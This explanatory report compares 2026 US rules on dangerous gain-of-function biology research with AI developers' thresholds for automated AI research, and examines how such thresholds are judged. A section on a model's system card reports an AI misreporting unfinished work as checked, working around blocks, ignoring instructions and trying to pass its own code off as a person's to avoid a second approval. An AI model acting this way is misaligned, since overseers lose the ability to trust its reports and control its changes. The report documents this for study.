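The horsepox synthesis fell outside the old list, but it now clearly produces a listed outcome because the team recreated an extinct virus. A reviewer who considered only the danger of horsepox might find no significant consequences, while another might see an information hazard because the knowledge is relevant to smallpox.

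The Boston University coronavirus would meet the new definition's condition about agents, but reviewers could still disagree about whether the experiment enhanced the virus, because the definition doesn't settle which baseline the virus should be compared with.

The new definition thus covers the main issue in the horsepox case, which the old one never did. The funding ban still applies only to research the government funds, so it would not affect the Canadian horsepox team, or the Boston University experiment if the university paid for it. However, any institution that receives federal life-science money must now evaluate all its life-science research, including privately funded work, and report any DGOF or potential DGOF research to its main federal funder every year. The government says that stopping privately funded research of this kind would require new legislation.

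### Do reviewers agree?

A definition based on consequences works only if different reviewers reach similar conclusions about the same project. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, which predates the DGOF definition, provides the most direct evidence on whether they do. In the study, 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students each assessed up to four real iGEM projects in 2021. They read a description of each project, worked through questions adapted from the government's DURC guide and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5.

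For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible scores, and their ratings varied about as much as the students' did. Two experts chosen at random agreed on only about 60% of the measures that a project needed, such as more training or closer monitoring. The experts' estimates of the share of all synthetic biology research that could be DURC ranged from 3% to 100%. Answering the government's questions did not noticeably help either, since the students' average ratings were much the same afterward.

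Committees should do better than individuals, because their members can share knowledge and correct each other. But a committee of five can easily miss a view that many experts hold. Two of the eight experts who gave advice on one project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts shared that view, the chance that a randomly chosen committee of five would include none of them is:

(1 − 2/8)⁵ ≈ 24%

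For another project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the figure is 51%. Two universities could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same proposal simply because their committees had different members.

The study probably overstates the disagreement in everyday review. Its organisers chose borderline projects, used a small sample and did not let reviewers question the scientists. Reviewers would surely agree much more about a routine diagnostic test or a plan to make Ebola virus spread through the air. But none of the four projects involved a listed agent, so policies at the time did not require formal review. The 2026 policy drops the list of agents and requires evaluation of all such work at institutions with federal life-science funding. The study's difficult cases are therefore a good guide to where the new definition will be hard to apply.

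Its suggested remedy is partly a return to lists. Where experts consistently agree, officials could turn the experts' conclusion into a standing rule so that committees don't have to decide the same question again. For example, more than 80% of assessments of one project that involved making a psychoactive drug recommended better security, so tighter security could become the default for similar work. The independent review body could develop such rules from its own decisions.

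### The first projects to be stopped

NIH began applying the executive order in 2025, before the policy supplied detailed definitions. It paused 40 projects as potential DGOF research, and Huxiu reports that about half of them concerned tuberculosis. Antibiotics can treat the disease and it spreads slowly, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous new outbreak. The 2024 policy had left the tuberculosis bacterium out of its main category, but that exclusion ended when the list was dropped. Drug resistance, a central problem in treating tuberculosis, is also one of the seven outcomes.

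Some of the other pauses are harder to explain because they stopped studies of the antibodies people produce against deadly viruses, although the researchers were not working directly with the viruses. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, ASM (2025) protested that the suspensions covered research "long recognized as essential to public health".

These pauses are a poor test of the finished policy, because officials acting under a temporary order had good reason to pause projects first and examine the details later. But they do show how much research a broad definition can cover before anyone has written down its limits. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the flagged projects would stay paused until both the agency's own requirements and the independent review body were in place.

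### The case for the policy and the objections

The government presents the policy as a simplification that combines "multiple, complex and subjective policies" into "a single, clear standard" (U.S. government). In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy a "paradigm shift" and the first explicit ban on research of this kind. He argues there and in *The Wall Street Journal* that some research is too risky to pursue at all, and that everyone involved should be accountable for assessing the rest.

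The policy is more unified, since one text and one review body replace several overlapping schemes. Its wider coverage also addresses a weakness in the lists of named pathogens. Government advisers had recommended in 2023 that officials look beyond those lists, although they proposed review rather than a ban. The claim that the policy removes subjectivity is much weaker, because checking a pathogen against a list required almost no judgment and the policy replaces that check with more forecasting.

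Some of the doubts come from people who want strict rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control of risky pathogen research, cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But he said the new policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall was harsher. She said she thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

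ASM supports strong oversight but has warned that broad definitions and high penalties would hold back preparation for outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Segal welcomed the attempt to bring other countries up to American standards. At home, he argued, the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), wanted to know which gap another oversight committee would fill. The new body's independence is a reasonable answer to her question, but Segal's objection remains, because better review can't recover the benefits of research that the government refuses to fund.

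*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary from the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), explains the definitions and new duties to FASEB's members and states no objection. It describes one of the seven outcomes as making a human population more susceptible to an agent, but the policy also covers animals and plants. A crop scientist who relied on the summary could miss a rule that applies to their work.

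### Designs that exist only on a computer

The policy lets scientists use federal money to develop biological models and software, and even to design new biological agents, as long as the work stays on a computer. The full rules apply once a proposal includes plans for laboratory work that would create or modify an agent in a way that could count as DGOF research.

The exception concerns "entities of concern", a term that covers research in countries the government designates and research abroad by designated institutions or people. Federal money can't support even purely computational life-science work that involves them. Eligibility here depends on who is involved and where, so two teams using identical software could differ in whether they qualify for funding.

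OSTP is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this light approach with the administration's warning in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that AI could help malicious actors make harmful pathogens.

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line at the laboratory. A design can't infect anyone until someone makes it, and a wider ban would catch a lot of harmless work on drugs and vaccines. Governments can also intervene when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in calling for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But they also warned in their letter that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. As models become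 able to do more of the difficult work, a ban on the final step depends more on people obeying it. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the definition of harmful consequences, which includes information hazards, since a dangerous design could be one.

The Biosecurity Data Levels, by Jassi Pannu and colleagues, address the stage that the policy exempts. They rank what an AI model could learn from a set of data by the outbreaks that might follow.

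Like the DGOF definition, this scheme starts from consequences, but its authors judge the scale of the harm in advance. Someone who manages a dataset would mainly need to check which viruses and traits it covers, whereas a DGOF reviewer has to decide for each project whether it could seriously damage society. The drawback is narrower coverage. The scheme's levels above open access concern viruses, so they would not restrict data about a dangerous bacterium, which the DGOF definition could include.

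Neither scheme specifies which questions an AI company's chatbot should answer. The July 2026 policy governs research at institutions that receive federal money, and its computational exemption is a choice about funding. A company could accept that choice and still refuse to help a customer with the same design, because it usually knows much less about the customer than a funding agency knows about a scientist.

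## How do AI developers define dangerous acceleration of AI research?

AI developers have written most of the definitions for AI research themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published a safety framework with a capability threshold for AI R&D. These thresholds describe how well a model does the work of AI researchers, or how much faster AI improves once models do that work, whereas the biology policies name experiments or results.

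There are three kinds:

- **Substitution:** the model can do a researcher's job.
- **Acceleration:** AI progress speeds up, often by a stated factor.
- **Contribution:** the model is worth as much as a named kind of assistant.

### The thresholds side by side

Anthropic's current wording dates from July 2026, Meta's from its April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company began rewriting its safety rules after its model Astra came close to the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September 2026.

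| Threshold | Kind | What counts as crossing | Baseline | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D, first test | Substitution | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Anthropic's own staff | Ambitious security projects, close monitoring of internal AI development, risk reports with outside review |
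| Anthropic, automated R&D, second test | Acceleration | AI capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research | The rate expected without much AI help, and the fastest past rate without it | Same as the first test |
| OpenAI, High | Contribution | The model is worth a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Tighter security |
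| OpenAI, Critical | Substitution or acceleration | An agent outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time, for several months | Human scientists, or the pace of 2024 | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Substitution | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar total cost | Google's own teams | Very strict security and a safety case |
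| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Acceleration | Use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress | "Historical rates" | Strict security and a safety case |
| Meta, Loss of Control 1 | Substitution, acceleration or both | The model can do research tasks typical of a senior research engineer, or AI progress speeds up substantially | Meta's engineers, or historical rates | Further analysis, then safeguards before release or further development |

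A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI's Critical level appears to have the harshest consequence, but a Critical rating does not necessarily stop a model permanently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to that level. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, for cybersecurity, and described stronger safeguards that would allow its release. A model rated Critical for self-improvement could be released the same way once OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate.

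Meta has moved in a similar direction. Its 2025 framework listed "Stop" as the measure for a critical model, and the 2026 version replaced this with "Develop with Mitigations". But Meta also made the upper levels easier to reach. A model now qualifies as high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario; previously, it had to "uniquely enable" one.

### What each kind of threshold misses

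Substitution thresholds have the advantage that managers know what their researchers do. The weakness is that a model can transform research without replacing anyone completely. Suppose AI does 80% of a team's work almost instantly, and people do the remaining 20% at their old pace. If nothing else holds the team up, it finishes in a fifth of the time:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

A strict substitution test checks whether a model can do a researcher's whole job, so it would miss a model that speeds up research fivefold but can't do all of the work. The test could also flag a model that barely speeds up research. For example, a laboratory could automate all its entry-level work and progress hardly any faster, because it was limited by computing power or good ideas rather than by a shortage of junior staff.

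The job may also change while the developer is testing for it. If models write most of the code, a research engineer's work becomes choosing problems and checking results, so a threshold tied to "the work of a research engineer" gets harder to reach even though its wording stays the same. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's cost conditions would also exclude a model that could replace the staff at ten times the cost, though a wealthy company or government might pay for it.

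Acceleration thresholds are closer to what people fear, which is progress too fast to control, but a developer usually can't measure the speed until the progress has happened. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this objection to OpenAI's test, which requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". At that pace, three months bring 15 months' worth of progress, and seven months bring almost three years' worth. The essay estimates that about three years' worth of progress would happen before the test is met. It also objects that OpenAI defines neither "several months" nor a "generational" improvement.

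The objection is strong against the speed test alone, but OpenAI's Critical level has an alternative test, which is whether an agent is better than human research scientists. The company calls this a leading indicator. It could give an earlier warning, although OpenAI would have to decide what "better" means for a job with so many parts.

The essay proposes halting development when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, reaches two months. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. An independent body would do the evaluation. The proposal would provide a number before the acceleration shows up in new models. But a time horizon measures success at tasks, so someone would still need to show that research speeds up dangerously at two months.

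Meta judges acceleration by how quickly models master new benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. Meta considers it reasonable to conclude that progress has accelerated substantially if models reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' release. This must happen in several fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge, and for at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within an 18-month period. The rule is unusually concrete, but the result depends on how hard benchmark writers make their tests. Acceleration could go unnoticed if new tests are much harder, and ordinary progress could look like acceleration if they are too easy. The measure also doesn't separate progress caused by AI researchers from that caused by larger data centres.

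OpenAI's High level is the only contribution threshold in the table. Its advantage is that it covers a model that helps everyone without replacing anyone. But the value of an assistant depends on the workplace. An extra engineer is very useful to a researcher with ten experiments to program, but much less useful to one waiting for chips to run a single experiment. Comparing a model to one assistant per researcher is also little help in predicting what happens when a company runs thousands of copies at once, day and night.

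### How Anthropic changed its wording

Anthropic has rewritten its AI R&D threshold more often than the other developers, and the changes show why such a threshold is hard to write. The company added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025.

A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic then had to protect the model better against theft. It also had to make a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

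The upper threshold, AI R&D-5, was "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in the computing power used for training with improvements that get more out of the same computing power. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic estimated how fast each part had grown between 2018 and 2024:

- computing power used to train leading models: 4.2 times a year
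- more efficient training methods: 2.8 times a year
- improvements made after the main training: 3 times a year, an informal estimate.

Multiplying the three components gives progress of about 35 times a year. A model would cross the threshold if it caused two years of such progress in one year, or roughly 1,000 times (35 × 35). This figure is imprecise because one of the components was an informal estimate and the final multiplication squares any error.

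By early 2026 Anthropic was finding its entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4, hard to apply. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) stated that its latest model had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out had become more subjective than the company liked. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect two weeks later, dropped the threshold. Anthropic (2026) gave a general reason for the rewrite, saying that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

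Version 3.0 kept one test for automated research. A model would cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This version dropped the thousandfold figure and the reference to effective scaling. It did not define "progress", so the test could mean that AI systems improved twice as fast or that researchers got twice as much done.

In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It also changed the baseline from the 2018–2024 pace to the rate of progress it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". A company could have exceeded the old baseline just by buying far more chips, without any research help from AI. Under the new text, it must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling. The same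 version added the substitution test, which is met if models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff.

Once AI does a large share of the research, nobody can observe this baseline, so the company has to estimate how fast people would have progressed without AI.

Version 3.4, in July 2026, added a requirement that progress also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models developed without much AI help. Suppose that rate was 10 units a year, but easy improvements have since run out and people working alone would now manage 4. If AI assistance brings the total back up to 10, progress is still below the required 20.

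- Under the April wording, progress is 2.5 times what people would achieve alone, which is enough to count as a doubling.
- Under the July wording, progress would have to reach 20 units, so the model is well below the threshold.

Anthropic chose this result deliberately. The company argues that if AI merely offsets a slowdown, there could be a strong case for expecting a steady trend and no runaway acceleration. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. The July version also requires further acceleration to seem "likely", while the April version required only that it "could" follow.

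The argument makes sense if the only worry is runaway speed. But in this example AI supplies 6 of the 10 units, so the company depends on AI for most of its progress even though its acceleration test has not been met. That dependence matters for other risks, such as a model sabotaging the research that people use to judge its safety. Anthropic covers sabotage with a separate threshold, but someone who looked only at the automated R&D threshold could miss this risk.

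### Why twice the labour is not twice the progress

Anthropic's April clarification matters because productivity and progress can be far apart. AI research needs both labour, to think of and program experiments, and computing power, to run them. A simple model of the relationship is:

progress = √(labour × compute)

Labour, computing power and progress are each measured relative to today, so all three start at 1. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and computing power stays the same, progress rises to √2, or about 1.41. To double progress, a company would need either four times the labour, since √4 = 2, or twice as much of both labour and computing power.

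In the example in Anthropic's policy, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for an effective increase of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an increase of 81 times. If only labour doubles, the square-root formula gives 1.41 years of progress in one year, for an increase of about 22 times, which is large but far below the threshold.

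The square root is an assumption, and people dispute how much weight labour should have. More generally, the formula can raise labour to some power *a* and compute to the power 1 − *a*. The answer is very sensitive to the choice:

| Weight on labour (*a*) | Progress if labour doubles | Labour needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | About 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
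| 0.7 | 1.62 times | About 2.7 times |

If computing power is fixed and labour has a weight of 0.5, OpenAI's fivefold test would require 25 times the labour, while Anthropic's doubling would require 4 times. The two thresholds are therefore much further apart than they appear from the numbers 5 and 2.

The same formula applies to Kahn's three-to-one figure for AI and human work at OpenAI. If each AI day were worth as much as a human day, and people still did as much as before, labour would quadruple and progress would double. But if the agents used a fifth of the computing power that experiments would otherwise get, the speed-up would fall to √(4 × 0.8), or about 1.79. It would be lower still if the agents' work was also easier or less valuable than the researchers' own.

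Real research may not follow any formula of this shape. Beyond a certain point, extra labour might add almost nothing because no chips are left for more experiments. Or AI researchers might find ways to learn the same things from smaller experiments, which would make computing power less of a limit. To infer progress from measured productivity, a developer has to take a position on these questions.

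### Who would be harmed, and by whom?

Anthropic's biological thresholds are easier to picture because they name an actor and a harm.

A model crosses the **CB-1** threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

A model crosses the **CB-2** threshold if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. With the model, the team could carry out the whole project, and the resulting weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more.

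CB-2 also changed in the May 2026 revision, which lowered the required harm and made the required ability more specific. In February 2026, the corresponding threshold in version 3.0 covered significant help to "threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Meta's framework defines its outcomes, numbered CB 1 to CB 3, differently, but they also specify the attackers' skill and the kind of weapon they might obtain.

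CB-2 and Anthropic's first test for automated R&D are both substitution thresholds, meaning that they are met when a model can take the place of skilled people. CB-2 concerns the world's few hundred weapons specialists, whose scarcity helps prevent a catastrophe. A scarcity of Anthropic research staff doesn't keep malicious actors from getting weapons, so replacing those staff is dangerous only if something goes wrong later, such as a model gaining abilities that nobody has tested.

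Almost everyone would want to stop a team seeking a biological weapon, whereas the organisation most likely to use a model for dangerous acceleration is an AI company doing its ordinary work. One of OpenAI's goals is to build an automated AI researcher, although it also wants to find ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". Its Critical threshold therefore describes something close to what it hopes to create.

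The frameworks mention harms from faster research, such as the upheaval in the balance of power that Anthropic fears. These harms are serious but too broad to help a tester decide which abilities to look for. Anthropic's threshold in principle includes automated research in energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company currently tests only for AI R&D, partly because it is easier to assess.

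Meta comes closest to naming a specific harm. Its Loss of Control 1 outcome is losing the ability to evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment. This could happen if, for example, new capabilities appear faster than the company can test for them. An evaluator could check for this by comparing how long safety tests take with how long it takes to produce the next model.

Yet Meta doesn't use that comparison to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. It first checks whether the model can reliably do software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. If so, the company looks at whether the model can do a senior research engineer's work, or whether progress has sped up. A model could pass these tests while safety evaluations kept pace because evaluators were using AI too, or evaluations could fall behind without any dramatic acceleration.

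Something like the second case has already happened in biology. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models helped people, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The delay came from slow laboratory work and the normal pace of releases, and Anthropic did not attribute it to automated AI research. The trial suggests that a threshold based on the gap between testing and development might give an earlier warning than one based on a doubling of progress.

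Leaving the final harm unnamed is defensible because faster AI progress could lead to many different disasters, and a list of them would probably omit the one that occurred. Meta similarly argues that many catastrophic harms from loss of control may not be foreseeable, so it concentrates on whether people can still evaluate and monitor their systems. Developers can also use a capability threshold to start preparing before anyone knows exactly which harm to expect.

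But without a named harm, it is much harder to decide which help to refuse. Under CB-1, a developer can at least ask whether an answer would bring a novice closer to a weapon. "Twice the rate of AI progress" provides no similar question, because an answer about training a model could contribute equally to a new safety test and to a more powerful successor.

The planned safeguards reflect this difference. For CB-1, Anthropic promises classifiers that block dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users. For automated R&D, it plans ambitious security research, complete records of important AI development work, systematic checks on how its models behave, and stronger testing of its safeguards against misuse. The plan includes no rule against helping customers with AI research. The broader recommendations for the industry do say that no user should become significantly more likely to cause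 a catastrophe, but applying them again requires deciding what the catastrophe is.

### What the law adds

California and the European Union require more openness about these decisions, but neither limits the pace of AI research. Anthropic says California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice are starting to require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) released its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules.

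Most duties in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act apply to large developers of the most advanced models. These developers must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they manage catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. The second duty is particularly relevant to automated research, much of which happens before a model's release.

However, the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several specified dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A sudden doubling of AI progress is not on that list, so a developer would have to connect it to one of the listed dangers before the law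 treated it as catastrophic.

The EU's code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes somewhat closer. One of the four risks that signatories must always assess is loss of control, which the code says could come from AI systems that autonomously create or improve other AI systems. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk and explain what they will do when a model reaches them. The code doesn't specify how much a model must speed up research or which job it must be able to replace, so two companies can set very different thresholds and both comply.

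Publication makes it easier for outsiders to notice those differences and any changes in a company's wording, but they still rely mostly on the developer to report whether its model has crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute that studies AI policy, welcomed the transparency of the company's new risk reports but observed that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". For biological thresholds, an outside laboratory can at least run its own trial with volunteers, but to test whether a company's research has doubled in speed, an outsider would need internal records of its experiments, staff and computing power.

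## Can anyone tell when a model has crossed an AI research threshold?

Anthropic decided in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and in September it decided the same about Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same models as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users. Both times, the company's reasons were that the model was not close to replacing its research staff and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

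Meanwhile, Claude was doing more and more of the company's work. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) described a securities filing in which Anthropic put its daily code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the August estimate on ratings by its own models.

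The two decisions and these figures can all be correct, but most of the evidence needed to check them is inside the company.

### How the earlier test became a matter of opinion

Anthropic used to test whether a model had crossed a threshold by giving it automated research tasks. If a model failed tasks that a researcher could do, it clearly couldn't do the researcher's job. This method stopped working once models began to pass. By February 2026, Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, and it acknowledged that ruling out its entry-level threshold had become difficult and subjective.

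METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "less than 50%", so employees who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as those who thought it was 45%.

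Five of the 16 gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its original review, METR (2026) found that one employee's answer was missing and that Anthropic had counted it as a no.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. But it based that view on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any important field in the months since its release. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked dangerous acceleration short of full automation, a case that the second test in the company's current policy covers.

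### Could the models replace the researchers?

For both Mythos models, Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's experience of working with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the report on a model's tests that accompanies its release, uses a sample of 886 everyday tasks inside the company. Claude searched the records for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and sorted them into groups, including:

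- stating an unverified guess as fact (41 cases)
- reporting work as finished or checked when it wasn't (16)
- working around a block instead of stopping (9)
- ignoring an explicit instruction or required step (4)
- inventing details (3).

In one case, an employee asked the model to monitor a software release. The model reported no sign of errors after checking for only one kind, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. In another case, it tried to label its own code as a person's work so that the change would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check blocked the attempt.

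These mistakes matter more than their low rates suggest, because someone has to check all of the model's work to find them. But Anthropic published no comparable count for its human engineers, who presumably also sometimes report untested work as tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the new model's weaknesses as more modest than those of some earlier models, but gives no counts.

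In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the scores Anthropic published in August. Mythos Preview, released in April, scored 54.8%, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. "Model 2", an internal model, scored highest at 62.8%. Anthropic does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a slightly larger set of problems, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Claude Opus 5.

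All of the published scores are well below 85%, but their order is odd. Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview, although Anthropic considers Mythos 5 more capable overall, and staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5. CoBench seems too crude to rank similar models. It also tests only how well a model diagnoses faults, so a model could score above 85% and still be poor at deciding what to research.

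METR, an outside evaluator, tested both models. It gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had run out of harder tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably automate" leading research projects that last several weeks.

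METR reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 after ten working days of access. The model did particularly well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. Its score was consistent with faster-than-expected improvement, but METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. The model was below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual reasoning, which need more judgment.

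METR's view carries weight because it doesn't sell models. But it relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. It also said it was not checking whether the company had complied with any particular threshold.

### Has progress doubled?

To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic combines many benchmark results into a single index, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. In April, Mythos Preview jumped above the line that earlier models had followed. Anthropic argues that if that jump had started a feedback loop, Mythos 5 should have risen even further above the line. Instead, Mythos 5 was about as far above the line as Mythos Preview. The company concludes that the jump was a single step up and that progress then continued at the old rate.

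In September it recalculated the scores:

| Model | Index score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress. At that rate, the 12 weeks between the two Mythos releases should have brought about 4 points, or about 8 if the pace had doubled. The actual gain was 2.5 points.

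This is evidence against a doubling, but it isn't precise. Each range is at least 9 points wide, and Mythos 5 had scored 161.29 in June, before the recalculation. The differences between models are probably more reliable than the individual scores, since flaws in the benchmarks should affect similar models in similar ways. Delay is a bigger problem, because faster research today may not produce a better model for months, and the company chooses when to release it.

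Anthropic also tracks acceleration with internal measures, most of which it keeps secret for competitive reasons. In June it said these measures showed that AI assistance was "well short of" doubling the pace of progress, with most of the gain in engineering. In September it again saw no clear sign of dramatic acceleration, but acknowledged that very recent acceleration would be hard to measure. It was also less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests were no longer very informative and it had seen early signs of possible acceleration.

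One of those tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the training four times as fast, and Mythos 5 made it about 70 times as fast. Anthropic found that earlier runs had used different processors. When it repeated the test on identical processors, Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42 times to 61 times.

Anthropic believes its models have been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress, but under the July wording of its policy, that does not count as crossing the threshold.

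### Can 45 times the code mean less than twice the progress?

Kwa (2026), in a personal view published on METR's site, worked through an earlier version of this puzzle. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Kwa's simplest formula assumes that AI helps only with coding:

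researcher output = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, producing 8 times as much code makes them √8, or 2.83, times as productive. To convert this into AI progress, Kwa gives labour a weight of 0.55, an estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. This gives 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times the progress, a little under a doubling.

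With 45 in the same formula, researchers become 6.7 times as productive and progress is about 2.8 times as fast. That would be well past a doubling, so if Anthropic's finding is correct, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. Under this formula, progress doubles when useful code rises about 12 times, so the finding holds if 45 lines today do no more than 12 did in 2024. Kwa suggests that code might have lost value because AI may use more lines to do the same job, and because people now build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. The rise from 8 times to 45 times in a single quarter also looks too steep to come from useful work alone, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

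The finding would also hold if coding used to take less than about a third of researchers' time, or if a shortage of computing power slows research more than Greenblatt's estimate implies.

The 26% figure is easier to reconcile. If the work that Claude led took no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI speeds up the rest of the work too. It could also be lower, because some of what Claude leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of software error. The fixes were useful, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years, but they did not bring the next model four years closer.

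### Why impressions and trials disagree

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, and METR also suspects that staff overestimated it.

METR has good reason to be wary of such answers. In its 2025 trial, it randomly decided which tasks open-source software developers could use AI for. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The slowdown is now out of date, since the trial involved models from early 2025 and developers who were partly still learning to use them, but the gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured results is still relevant.

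According to Kwa, METR later could not run another randomised trial because developers were too keen to use AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to work without it, so a trial of those who still volunteered would tend to understate the benefit. METR's more recent evidence is a survey in which engineers and researchers estimated their own gain at around two times on average. A trial from 2025 can't show whether that figure is right for the models of late 2026.

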